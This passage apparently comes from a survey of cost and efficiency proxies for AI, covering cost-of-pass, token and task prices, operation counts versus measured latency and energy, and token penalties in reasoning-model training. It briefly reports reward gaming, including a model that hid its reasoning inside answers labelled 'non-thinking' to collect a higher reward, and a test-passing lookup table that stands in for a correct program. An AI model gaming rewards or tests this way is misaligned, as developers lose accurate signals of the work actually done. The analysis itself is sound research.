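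Suppose a question is 100 tokens long and its answer is 5 tokens. A 50-token hint cuts the thinking a model needs from 1,000 tokens to 100 without changing its chance of success. If the model has to generate the thinking, the hint cuts the charge from about 32,300 to 3,500 and is worth 3.2 bits. If the model only has to read the thinking, the hint cuts the charge from about 1,260 to 410 and is worth 1.6 bits.

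Pass tried both conventions on twelve grade-school maths problems with a small reasoning model. For each problem, he ran the model 64 times with the first step of a correct solution and 64 times without it. Under the generated-thought convention, the step had positive value at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distribution for six problems. The value was close to zero for several of these under the other convention. In five of the six, the step made the right answer less likely if the model had to answer at once, so it would have looked harmful under a measure that ignored thinking.

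Pass describes both conventions as "stylized approximations" of a cost that depends on the implementation. The first fits when the thinking has to be generated again on every attempt, and the second fits when it has been saved. Results from twelve problems and one small model give little evidence of how often the choice matters in practice.

Prompt value would also be easy to exploit if people were paid by it. Pass imagines a proof with a random string attached. The model has almost no chance of guessing the string, so a prompt that supplies it has a value of many bits even though it adds nothing to the proof. He suggests scoring a standard form of the result where possible, such as a proof checker's verdict, because padding can't affect that.

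### Moving work out of the count

The ten-bit hint in the search example cut the count from 1,048,576 tests to 1,024, but the lower count leaves out the work of finding those ten bits. The checker accepts only complete strings, so a helper with no other information must find the whole string to learn its first ten bits. Including the helper's tests, the total is 1,049,600, slightly more than without the hint.

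The count thus depends on what the evaluator includes in the system. Language models often run inside a controller, a program that writes prompts, checks answers and decides whether to try again. An evaluator who counts the whole workflow includes the work of writing prompts, but one who counts only the model leaves it out, so a better controller makes the model look more efficient.

With several agents, this choice can reverse a comparison. Sunehag cites Toby Ord's analysis of OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on the benchmark SEC-Bench Pro. Ord estimates that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same score, and that sixteen needed about four times as many. Each of the sixteen therefore used about a quarter as many tokens as the single agent. An evaluator who checked only one agent's log would conclude that the work had fallen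 by about three quarters, when the total had roughly quadrupled.

Precomputation moves work to an earlier date. A chess engine with an endgame table does little work during the endgame because someone built the table beforehand. Sunehag treats obtaining such a resource as a separate task, whose depth he calls acquisition depth. Suppose building a table takes a million steps, each use saves 1,000 steps, and upkeep takes 200 steps per use. The table reduces total work only after 1,250 uses, but someone who minimises only the work done during play would build it even for a single use.

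Training a language model is also work done in advance, and a count of the tokens in its answers leaves that work out. A price can include some of it, since sellers hope to recover the cost of training, so money can cover more of the total work than tokens do. How much more depends on the seller's strategy, and a company that sells below cost to win customers may recover none of its training cost.

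Some shortcuts reduce the total work without shifting it elsewhere. The shortcut for the row of cells is a short program that works for arbitrarily long rows without storing any past results. Finding it took some thought, but every use then saves work. An evaluator can't tell such a shortcut from a stored table by running time alone.

### Scores at different budgets

A single cost per task also hides how performance changes with the budget. Many AI systems score higher when they can spend more, so a fuller description gives the score as a function of expenditure, which can be money, tokens or time. We can then compare two systems by what each spends to reach the same score. Here are three invented systems:

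| Score | Cost with A | Cost with B | Cost with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1 | $3 | $5 |
| 40 | $10 | $30 | $20 |
| 60 | $100 | $300 | $50 |

B costs three times as much as A at every score, so on a chart with a logarithmic cost axis, its curve is A's curve moved sideways. A single ratio describes the whole comparison only when the curves are related this way. C costs five times as much as A for a score of 20, twice as much for 40 and half as much for 60. Their curves cross, so neither system's grasp dominates the other's, at least when work is measured in dollars. A is the better choice with a budget of $10 per task, and C is better with $50.

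A price change alone can also create or remove a crossing. If A's seller halves its prices, C costs ten times as much as A at a score of 20, four times as much at 40 and the same at 60. A then costs no more than C at any score in the table, even though both systems do the same computations as before.

A single cost ratio often can't describe the difference between two models. McFadyen and colleagues (2026) found that gains between generations came mainly from solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, rather than from greater efficiency. If an older model can't reach a score at any price, no cost ratio exists at that score. A report that a new model is "five times cheaper" can therefore omit the most important improvement or describe only the easy tasks.

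The curves are also hard to measure. An agent that knows it has $100 may spend the first $10 exploring, so its score at that point is a poor guide to how it would do with a budget of $10. Separate runs at each budget avoid this problem, but they cost more.

### Cost-of-pass

When a task has only two outcomes, success and failure, the probability of success can serve as the score. Erol and colleagues (2025) combine it with cost in a measure called cost-of-pass:

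cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability of success

Cost-of-pass is the average cost of getting one correct answer by trying repeatedly. It equals the cost per attempt divided by the probability of success p, because a correct answer takes 1/p independent attempts on average. A model that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $0.50. One that costs $0.30 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $0.33, so it is cheaper per correct answer despite costing three times as much per attempt.

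Pass gets the same formula for a fixed stretch of thinking, because his version of Levin's measure is log₂(κ(t)/probability). If we picture Levin's original measure in terms of coin flips, the probability of success is 2⁻ᴸ and each attempt takes T steps.

The formula leaves out the cost of checking answers. If checking each attempt costs $1, the two models' figures become $5.50 and $1.44, and the cheap model's figure rises from 1.5 times the other's to 3.8 times.

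It also assumes that attempts are independent. If a model always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 20%, but retrying doesn't help, and its cost-of-pass on the rest is infinite. Erol and colleagues therefore define the measure for each problem separately. They also define a frontier version, which uses the model or human expert with the lowest cost-of-pass on each problem.

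An average may still be the wrong measure for a user who needs reliability. In one of Sunehag's examples, two systems succeed on 10% and 40% of attempts, and every attempt costs the same. They need 10 and 2.5 attempts on average, a ratio of 4. To have at least a 90% chance of success, they need budgets of 22 and 5 attempts, a ratio of 4.4, so the two measures give similar ratios in this case.

A more serious problem is that the pass requiring the least work may not meet the intended goal. Suppose the task is to write a program that works on every input, but the test covers only some of them. A lookup table of the tested answers takes 50 units of work to write, while a correct program takes 500. Anyone who minimises the work needed to pass will write the table. More generally, according to Sunehag, every least-work pass fails the intended goal exactly when passing the test takes less work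 than both passing it and meeting the goal. The problem gets worse as shortcuts take less work, even if the test stays the same.

### Token prices and task prices

Public claims about falling AI costs often refer to the price per token, but customers mostly want finished tasks:

price per task = price per token × tokens per task

If a model charges $10 per million tokens and uses 20,000 tokens on a task, the task costs $0.20. A successor that charges half as much but thinks through 100,000 tokens costs $0.50 for the same task. (What happens when developers penalise long thinking during training is a subject for a later section.)

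*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows that even the price per token has no single trend. The paper combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, an index that followed each model's own price fell by about 7% a year, while an index that held capability constant fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%). The two differ because sellers seldom changed the price of a model already on sale, while new models were more capable and sold at similar prices. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly.

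The 40% figure is fairly uncertain. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, and the index didn't fall from January to July 2026. Zhu used list prices, which can differ from what large customers pay, and weighted every listing equally, regardless of how much people used it.

The estimate also depends heavily on the capability scale. Six of the benchmarks that anchor the scale showed signs that their questions had been in models' training data. Removing these benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but the estimated fall shrank from 59% to 32% a year under one of Zhu's three statistical treatments. The index multiplies gaps in capability by the price of capability, so it depends on the spacing between models as well as their order. The scale is therefore a proxy that preserves order well enough to choose a model but not to measure a rate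 of change.

Other studies track the cost of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed benchmark score, and they find much faster declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) reports that this cost fell almost 32-fold a year for higher-performance models and about 1.7-fold for the least capable. Its data on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, were too limited to rule out no progress. It also reports that a significant part of the apparent progress on some benchmarks came from using more expensive models. The cost of matching last year's best score can therefore fall sharply while the cost of achieving this year's best score rises.

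Zhu found no clear decline in the price of completed tasks after holding quality constant, and all twelve intervals included zero. This is weak evidence that task prices have stayed flat, because Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, made in July or August 2026, and assumed they held for all earlier months. His series also include just 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman place on the cost frontier in a separate dataset. Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and Zhu says his data can't test their result. A proper test would need token counts for the same tasks from the months when each price applied.

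## Operation counts as a target in neural network design

People who design neural networks often want one that runs fast and uses little energy, but many have minimised the number of operations instead. Anyone with the right device can measure running time and energy directly, so this proxy is easier to check than most, and researchers have published many measurements of how well it tracks them.

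### From operations to seconds

*On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) separates two things that determine a network's running time:

running time = operations / (the chip's peak rate × the fraction of that rate it achieves)

Running time is the number of operations divided by the rate at which the chip performs them, and an operation count leaves out the rate. Two networks with the same count can differ severalfold in running time if one keeps the chip's arithmetic circuits busy and the other leaves them idle.

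A chip's arithmetic circuits are often idle because the data hasn't arrived. Suppose a chip can do 100 trillion operations per second and move 1 trillion bytes per second to or from memory. A program then has to do at least 100 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. Adding two long lists of 16-bit numbers moves 6 bytes per addition, so the chip reaches less than 0.2% of its peak rate. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes over 1,000 operations per byte, if each number crosses to or from memory only once. Engineers call the first program memory-bound and the second compute-bound. The operation count is a good guide to running time only for compute-bound programs.

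Parallelism also affects running time. A graphics card does thousands of operations at once, but in a series of layers, each one can't start until the previous one finishes. The card can therefore finish one wide layer sooner than a series of narrow layers with the same total number of operations.

The count also ignores the number format. The earlier estimate of 2.24 joules for reading a 7-billion-parameter model once assumes 16 bits per parameter. With 4 bits it would be 0.56 joules, for the same number of operations. If the chip can't multiply 4-bit numbers directly, it first has to expand them, which adds operations, so a developer who minimised the count would reject the change. (These are calculated figures, and the lower precision can also make the model less accurate.)

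### Equal counts, different speeds

In *ShuffleNet V2*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built test networks with roughly equal operation counts and timed them on a graphics card and a phone chip. They count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, as is common in work on image networks.

Their first test concerns a layer that turns c₁ numbers (channels) at each point of an image into c₂ numbers. For an image of h × w points:

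operations = hw × c₁ × c₂

memory accesses = hw × (c₁ + c₂) + c₁ × c₂

If the product of the input and output channel counts, c₁ × c₂, is fixed, the layer needs the fewest memory accesses when c₁ and c₂ are equal. With 56 × 56 points, a layer with 128 input and 128 output channels needs about 819,000 accesses. A layer with 36 input and 432 output channels needs about 1,483,000, despite using 5% fewer operations. On the graphics card, the network built from the unequal layers ran at half the speed of the one built from equal layers.

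The results for this and two other changes were:

| Change at a roughly equal count | Slowdown on the graphics card | Slowdown on the phone chip |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times as many channels on one side as on the other | 2.0× | 1.3× |
| channels split into 8 separate groups | 3.9× | 1.4× |
| one operator replaced by four smaller ones in sequence | 3.3× | 1.05× |

These are the smallest layers in each test. With four times as many channels, the slowdowns on the graphics card were 1.4×, 1.9× and 1.2×. In a fourth test, Ma and colleagues removed two steps that contribute very little to the operation count: setting negative numbers to zero, and adding a layer's input to its output. The network then ran 17% faster on both devices.

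"ShuffleNet V2: Practical Guidelines for Efficient CNN Architecture Design" concludes that designers should use equal numbers of input and output channels, use few groups, avoid chains of small operators and remove steps that handle each number separately. These rules aim to increase speed at a given operation count, and following them can reduce accuracy. For example, splitting channels into groups lets a designer use more channels for the same number of operations, which can make a network more accurate.

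Whether a complete network with fewer operations runs faster depends on the device. MobileNet v1 does 569 million operations per image and its successor, MobileNet v2, does about 300 million. In timings by Ma and colleagues, v1 was 37% faster on the graphics card and 27% slower on the phone chip, so the network with fewer operations was faster only on the phone.

Across all the networks timed on both devices, the operation count has a distortion of about 17 as a proxy for running time on the graphics card, but only about 3 on the phone chip. Much of the distortion on the card probably comes from small networks that leave most of the card idle. The largest MobileNet v1 uses 14 times as many operations as the smallest, but takes only twice as long on the card and 5.6 times as long on the phone chip.

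Ma and colleagues also designed a network that follows their rules, and it ran 58% faster on the graphics card than a MobileNet v2 with a similar operation count. This is weaker evidence than the equal-count tests because they had an interest in the result and reimplemented several of the competing networks.

### Different costs, different winners

Designers also use other proxies for efficiency, such as the number of parameters. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) shows that the choice of measure can decide which network looks best. The Universal Transformer uses the same parameters in every layer, so it looks efficient by parameter count but inefficient by operation count. The Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few for each input. It looks inefficient by parameter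 count but efficient by operation count and speed.

Models can also rank differently by operation count than by speed. Dehghani and colleagues enlarged an image model by adding layers and by making each layer wider. A 48-layer version and a wide version had similar numbers of operations and parameters, and the deep one looked clearly better relative to either count. It lost this clear advantage when compared by running time, because more of the wide version's work can happen in parallel.

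Within a single family of designs, the measures mostly agree. One of their tables covers four versions of an image model that differ only in the size of the patches into which they cut a picture:

| Patch width in pixels | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 16 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| 32 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

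The operation count ranks all four correctly and has a distortion of only 1.6. The parameter count ranks them in exactly the wrong order.

Measuring training time directly can still mislead if the measurement stops too early. Dehghani and colleagues cite Goodhart's law and warn that people will game training time once it becomes the main metric. For example, lowering the learning rate early makes a network improve sooner but level off at a lower accuracy. Anyone who times training only up to a modest accuracy will then choose the worse schedule.

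### More operations in less time

FlashAttention, the attention method from the first section, computes the same result as the standard method, which makes comparing them an unusually clean test. *FlashAttention* compares the two on one A100 graphics card, for the attention computation in a medium-sized GPT-2 with texts of 1,024 tokens. The figures include the backward pass, which is used in training to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

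| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Running time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention does 13% more operations and runs 5.7 times as fast.

Attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, which makes about a million scores for 1,024 tokens. The inputs to this step are three tables of only 65,536 numbers each. The standard method writes all the scores to the card's main memory, reads them back to turn them into weights, writes the weights and reads those back too. FlashAttention instead:

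1. loads a block of the inputs that fits in the small, fast memory on the chip;
2. computes that block's scores and its contribution to the output without leaving the chip;
3. keeps a running maximum and a running sum for each token, so that it can rescale earlier contributions when a new block changes the total;
4. discards the scores and, in the backward pass, computes them again.

The last step adds operations but avoids reading the scores from main memory. An A100 moves at most about 2 terabytes per second, so moving the standard method's 40.3 gigabytes takes at least 20 milliseconds, about half of the method's running time. At that rate, FlashAttention's memory traffic takes a little over 2 milliseconds.

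Memory traffic would have been a better target than operations here, but only up to a block size of about 256. Increasing the block size to that level reduced both the traffic and the running time, but beyond it other factors limited the speed.

Before FlashAttention, researchers tried to speed up attention by approximating it, but many of their methods ran no faster despite using far fewer operations. A large enough reduction eventually saves time, however. As *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes, FlashAttention's operations and memory traffic still grow with the square of the text's length, and in the original tests some approximate methods overtook it on texts longer than about 1,000 tokens.

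### Automated search for fewer operations

In neural architecture search, a program proposes thousands of designs, tests them and moves towards those that score well. *EfficientNet* (2019) describes a search that scored each design by

accuracy × (operations / 400 million)^−0.07

Doubling the operations multiplies the score by 0.95, so it raises the score only if accuracy rises by about 5% in relative terms. The designers chose operations over running time because they weren't targeting any particular device.

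The resulting networks had very few operations for their accuracy, but they ran slowly on data-centre chips. The smallest, EfficientNet-B0, does 0.39 billion operations, compared with 4.1 billion for ResNet-50, an older network designed by hand. But on one graphics card, B0 processed 510 images per second and ResNet-50 processed 536, according to *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020). *Revisiting ResNets* (2021) reports that an updated ResNet did 1.8 times as many operations as the larger EfficientNet-B6, with similar accuracy, but was 2.7 times as fast on Google's TPU chips and 3.3 times as fast on a V100 graphics card.

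EfficientNet relies heavily on depthwise-separable convolutions, which filter each channel separately and then mix the channels in a second step. *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (2021) reports that these convolutions take 8 to 9 times less computation than ordinary convolutions with 3 × 3 filters, but leave much of a TPU's multiplication hardware unused. A later version, EfficientNet-X, put some ordinary convolutions back. *EfficientNetV2* (2021) describes another successor, designed with a search that included training speed.

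The operation count that the *EfficientNet* search minimised seems to have been a decent proxy for latency (the time to process one image) on at least one phone. A year earlier, *MnasNet* (2018) had described a search through the same space of designs, with nearly the same formula but with latency measured on that phone in place of operations. The *EfficientNet* paper notes that the two searches produced similar networks. The count seems to have caused problems mostly when people ran the networks on other kinds of chip.

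MnasNet measured latency because operation counts had misled other designers even on phones. On a Pixel 1 phone, MobileNet v1, with 575 million operations, took 113 milliseconds, while NASNet-A, from an earlier search, took 183 milliseconds with 564 million. The new search timed about 8,000 sampled designs on Pixel 1 phones and produced a network that took 78 milliseconds and classified 75.2% of images correctly, compared with 74.0% for NASNet-A.

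Using measured latency as a target accounts for only part of the improvement. When the designers added latency to the score but kept NASNet's search space, latency fell to 100 milliseconds and accuracy fell to 72.0%. The rest of the gain came with a new search space that allowed different kinds of layer in different parts of the network. The comparison with NASNet also doesn't test operations against latency as a target, because NASNet's search scored networks on accuracy alone.

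*Latency-Aware Differentiable Neural Architecture Search* (2020) tests this more directly by running the same kind of search with a penalty on operations and with a penalty on latency. The latency penalty produced faster networks at comparable operation counts, partly because changing how layers connect can change the running time without changing the count. The paper compares only two settings of each search, so it provides little evidence about the typical size of the gain.

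### Latency on the wrong device

A latency measurement is itself a proxy if the network will run on another device. Cai, Zhu and Han (2018), in *ProxylessNAS*, searched separately for a graphics card, a server processor and a phone, and then timed each resulting network on all three:

| Network designed for | Accuracy | Graphics card | Server processor | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| graphics card | 75.1% | 5.1 ms | 204.9 ms | 124 ms |
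| server processor | 75.3% | 7.4 ms | 138.7 ms | 116 ms |
| phone | 74.6% | 7.2 ms | 164.1 ms | 78 ms |

Each of the three networks is the fastest on the device it was designed for. Choosing a network for the phone by timing all three on the graphics card would select the one that is slowest on the phone, where it takes 59% longer than the fastest. The phone's network is also the least accurate, which may explain a little of its speed. The graphics card's network is shallow and wide, so it can do more of its work in parallel, while the server processor's network is deep and narrow.

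*One Proxy Device Is Enough for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021) reports a more optimistic result. Latency rankings often carry over from one device to another, especially between devices of the same type, so a designer can search with measurements from a single device and lose almost nothing. The rankings agree less well between different types, such as a phone and a small TPU. The paper's remedy is to measure a few networks on the target device and correct the predictions. A designer who skips that correction risks a penalty like the 59% above.

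Latency also depends on software. Ma and colleagues describe a way of breaking up convolutions that cuts operations by 75% but runs slower on graphics cards, because the standard library is specially optimised for the original 3 × 3 convolutions. An update to the library could reverse that ranking on the same card.

Even a search aimed at one phone often uses predicted latency, since a precise measurement takes about 20 seconds per network. Cai and colleagues fitted a predictor to 4,000 timed networks, and its typical error on other networks was 0.75 milliseconds. They used the predictor during the search but reported a measured latency for the final network. An error in the predictor could therefore make them miss a better design, but it couldn't make the reported latency too low.

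### Language models

For ordinary language models in one family, operation counts still predict energy well. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) measured Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on a fixed workload and found that energy rose almost linearly with the number of parameters (R² = 0.998). These models do roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the operation count would fit about equally well. The fit doesn't show that arithmetic uses most of the energy, because a bigger model has proportionally more parameters to read from memory as well as to multiply. Nearly all the energy was used to generate tokens, and the speed of that step tends to be limited by memory access when few requests run together.

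Operation counts also predict energy use well for image generators. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (2025) fits an energy formula based on operation counts to some models and reports that the formula also worked for models with a different architecture and on a second type of graphics card. Repeated denoising steps account for most of the computation in these models, so most of it is of one kind.

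Mixture-of-experts models weaken the link between operations and energy, because the operations per token depend only on the parameters used for that token, while the memory needed depends on all of them. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) measured Qwen 3 models on B200 graphics cards. Based on operations, a model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token should need about a tenth of the energy of an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, but it needed between a quarter and a third. The operation count correctly predicts which model uses less energy, but overstates the ratio between them by a factor of three. A larger model, which uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token, does fewer operations per token than the 32-billion model but used more energy, because it needs more cards to hold all its parameters.

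How badly the count does also depends on how many tokens a card processes together. If each token uses one in s of a model's n experts, then *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the average number of experts that a batch of b tokens needs as

n × (1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵇ)

In a mixture-of-experts model with 64 experts that uses 8 per token, processing one token requires reading the weights of 8 experts from memory, but a batch of 16 tokens requires reading about 56. An ordinary model with the same operations per token would read the equivalent of 8 experts for the whole batch, a seventh as much. In a very large batch, so many tokens share each read that arithmetic takes most of the time in both models, and the operation count becomes a better guide to running time again.

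Small devices show a similar gap. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) found that on a Jetson, a low-power computer, the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE used about 2.1 times as much energy per token as an ordinary model with similar operations per token. The paper concludes that energy follows total parameters, but OLMoE has 6.9 times as many parameters as the ordinary model, so its energy use falls between what the operation count and the parameter count would predict. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (2025) also found that OLMoE used more energy than a comparable ordinary model, by up to 54%, but attributed this to slow software for the expert layers. If that is right, better code could narrow the gap without changing the operation count.

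Barba Roque and colleagues consider running time a more accurate proxy for energy than operation counts, though measuring it requires running the model. Energy is running time multiplied by average power, so running time misstates relative energy use only to the extent that average power differs between models. On the Jetson, OLMoE drew 8.5 watts on average and the ordinary models drew 11.3 to 11.7, so comparing these models by running time distorts their relative energy use by a factor of at most about 1.4.

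Researchers still use operation counts to decide how to build such models. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), a study of how many experts a model should have and use, takes theoretical operations as its proxy for the cost of both training and running a model. Extra experts add almost nothing to this count as long as each token uses the same number of them, because the only added work is choosing among them. A company that designed by this count could end up with a model like the 235-billion-parameter one, which needs extra cards to hold parameters that most tokens don't use.

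One remedy is to count memory traffic separately. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates energy as a sum of terms for arithmetic, reading parameters, and writing and reading the stored results for earlier text. This is the weighted sum from the section on order preservation, now with a nonzero weight on memory reads. The weights still have to come from measurements. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) criticises an earlier method that divided a model's operations by the chips' theoretical operations per joule, because that method's accuracy on real workloads is uncertain. The weights in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* are for Nvidia's H100-class graphics cards, so a developer with other hardware would need to measure them again.

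## Token penalties in the training of reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often thousands of tokens of it, before it answers. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, usually on problems with known answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. If the score depends only on correctness, nothing discourages needlessly long working. Many developers therefore add a charge for tokens:

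reward = correctness − λ × tokens

Correctness is 1 or 0, and λ (lambda) is the penalty per token, measured in correct answers. The objective V is the value of correct answers minus the actual cost of producing them, for which the token count is the proxy.

### Right order, wrong ratio

Suppose a model can answer a question briefly, using 1,000 tokens, or at length, using 4,000. The short answer is correct 60% of the time and the long one 70%. λ is 0.05 per thousand tokens, but the long answer really costs only twice as much as the short one:

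| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being correct | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Token charge | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average reward | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Real cost | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| True net value | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The token count ranks the two costs correctly but misstates their sizes, and training still pushes the model towards the worse answer. This happens because the reward subtracts the cost from another quantity, so the size of the cost matters as well as its rank. The correct ranking would be enough for someone who only wanted the cheapest answer.

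An error like this is easy to make. Suppose reading the question and its attached documents costs as much as generating 2,000 tokens, so the short answer costs the equivalent of 3,000 tokens and the long one 6,000. A developer who divides the short answer's total cost by its 1,000 tokens gets a λ of 0.05, but generating another thousand tokens costs only 0.0167. With a λ of 0.0167, the long answer scores higher by the correct margin, because the reading cost is the same for both answers and cancels out. λ should therefore be the cost of one more token, which can be much lower than the average cost per token.

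No single per-token penalty λ is right if the resources used per token change as an answer gets longer. In some model designs, each token takes more energy the more text precedes it, so a λ that suits short answers penalizes long ones too little.

### How training can cancel λ

Even a well-chosen λ may have no effect. A common training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

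advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEAD*, point out that λ drops out of this formula when every attempt is correct. Suppose four correct attempts use 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. With a λ of 0.05 per thousand tokens, their rewards are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Making λ a hundred times smaller shrinks both the differences between rewards and their standard deviation by that factor, so the advantages stay the same. λ also cancels when every attempt is wrong, and the algorithm then trains the model to give shorter wrong answers.

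Preferring the shortest of several correct attempts is right at any positive λ, but a saving worth almost nothing can cause as large an update as the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so brevity learned on easy questions can carry over to hard ones. *APR* (2026) derives the same cancellation for all-correct groups and avoids it by training only on questions with both correct and incorrect attempts.

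*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) raises a related worry, that correct attempts can get a negative advantage if most of the group is correct. If 15 of 16 attempts are correct and λ is 0.05 per thousand tokens, any correct attempt more than 1,250 tokens longer than average gets a negative advantage. This is less of a flaw than it seems if λ is the true cost, because the extra tokens then cost more than the one-in-sixteen chance of failure they might have avoided.

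### Savings and collapses on maths problems

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on about 15,000 maths problems with 16 attempts per problem. One of their rewards is the simple formula above, with a λ of about 0.037 per thousand tokens. They tested the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
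|---|---|---|
| none | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| correctness only, 1,000 steps | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| token penalty, 400 steps | 86.8% | 3,279 |
| token penalty, 1,200 steps | 68.0% | 561 |
| adaptive bonus for short correct answers, 1,200 steps | 88.4% | 2,134 |

After 400 training steps with the token penalty, the model used 41% fewer tokens and its accuracy had dropped by only two points. By step 1,200 it had almost stopped reasoning, and its score on AIME 2025, a contest with 30 hard problems, had fallen from 30% to zero.

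The collapsed model does badly even by the penalised reward, so λ is probably not to blame. Applying the reward formula to the test results gives about 0.68 before training, 0.75 after 400 steps and 0.66 after 1,200. These figures are rough, because the actual reward applied to the training problems and penalised only reasoning tokens. They suggest that training eventually lowered the proxy along with the objective. If so, the collapse was more a failure of the training algorithm than a case of Goodhart's law.

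Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse in accuracy to length penalties on wrong answers. In one set of runs, they gave correct answers a bonus for brevity and varied the length penalty on wrong ones. All three runs with this penalty ended at 62–66% accuracy, even when its weight was only 0.01. Without the penalty, one run kept 84.4% accuracy with 59% fewer tokens, while another collapsed to 59.6%. Across all their experiments, accuracy collapsed in all eight cases where the reward included a continuous length penalty on wrong answers, and in one of the other six.

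I find the pattern more convincing than the explanation. Lee and colleagues argue that advantages can grow without limit when every attempt at a question is wrong and nearly the same length. But in a group of 16, no value can be more than about 3.9 standard deviations from the average. A weaker version of the argument still works, because tiny differences in length cause full-sized updates. Their printed general formula also gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, the opposite of what their analysis assumes, so it isn't clear exactly what some of the runs tested.

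One remedy gives the bonus for short answers only when they are correct, measures length against a running average, and reduces the bonus when accuracy drops. Training with it cut tokens by 62% with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on correctness alone had already cut them by 26%, so the bonus cut the remaining tokens by about 48%.

Results on hard problems are mixed but mostly good. Accuracy on the hardest level of MATH-500 fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. MATH-Hard is better evidence because it has 1,324 hard problems, and accuracy there rose from 76.4% to 78.1% with 56% fewer tokens. The fixed bonus did much worse. The run that kept 84.4% on MATH-500 fell from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a harder set, so a developer who checked only MATH-500 would have missed most of the damage. These results come from one small model and very few runs.

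*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used an even simpler penalty on a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B. An answer longer than a fixed limit, such as 4,000 tokens, gets no reward. They report answers over 70% shorter with no loss of accuracy, and argue that the training algorithm matters more than the form of the penalty. Their algorithm standardises rewards over the whole batch instead of within each question, and drops questions on which every attempt earns the same reward. It also allows larger updates for improbable words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning.

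Without that last step, the model settled at about 2,000 tokens even though it could have used 4,000 with no penalty. Liu and colleagues attribute this unintended shortening to easy questions, which made up nearly 40% of a batch late in training.

Shorter answers can also raise accuracy when time is limited, because a model can produce several in parallel. Liu and colleagues report a 27% accuracy gain over the original model on AIME 2024 for the same measured thinking time. But training on a small dataset made answers 55% shorter and lowered accuracy on some tasks. Merging the trained model's parameters with the original's restored the accuracy, with answers still 47% shorter.

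How much reasoning a model can cut without losing accuracy depends on how easy the questions are for it. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model could still solve grade-school problems with 90% less reasoning, but that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs.

### Work that escapes the charge

Instead of penalizing each token, some developers give a correct answer a higher reward if it has no separate thinking section, hoping that the model will skip thinking on easy questions. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, examined a model from the first stage of AutoThink, a training method of this kind. On AIME 2024, the responses that counted as "non-thinking" averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for the others. The model had moved its reasoning into the answer, where it still earned the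 higher reward, although a plain token count would have included it.

Gan and colleagues fixed this by limiting the length of non-thinking answers. For each question, the limit is twice the average length of the text that follows the thinking section in attempts that include one. On AIME 2024, non-thinking answers then averaged 995 tokens. Across five maths benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer fell from 12,736 tokens to 5,893, while its accuracy rose from 37.0% to 41.0%. Most of the reduction came from shorter thinking, since the model skipped thinking in fewer than 30% of answers on every benchmark.

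Token counts also miss some computation, especially when models can run programs or search the web. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens of code that check a million cases. At a λ of 0.05 per thousand tokens, the penalty is 0.005, however long the code runs. Reasoning through the problem in 3,000 tokens would incur a penalty of 0.15. Training then favours the program even if it uses ten times as much electricity, though often the program does use less. The maths experiments above count only generated text, so they don't show how often training shifts heavy computation into tools.

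### The price of sampling by a proxy

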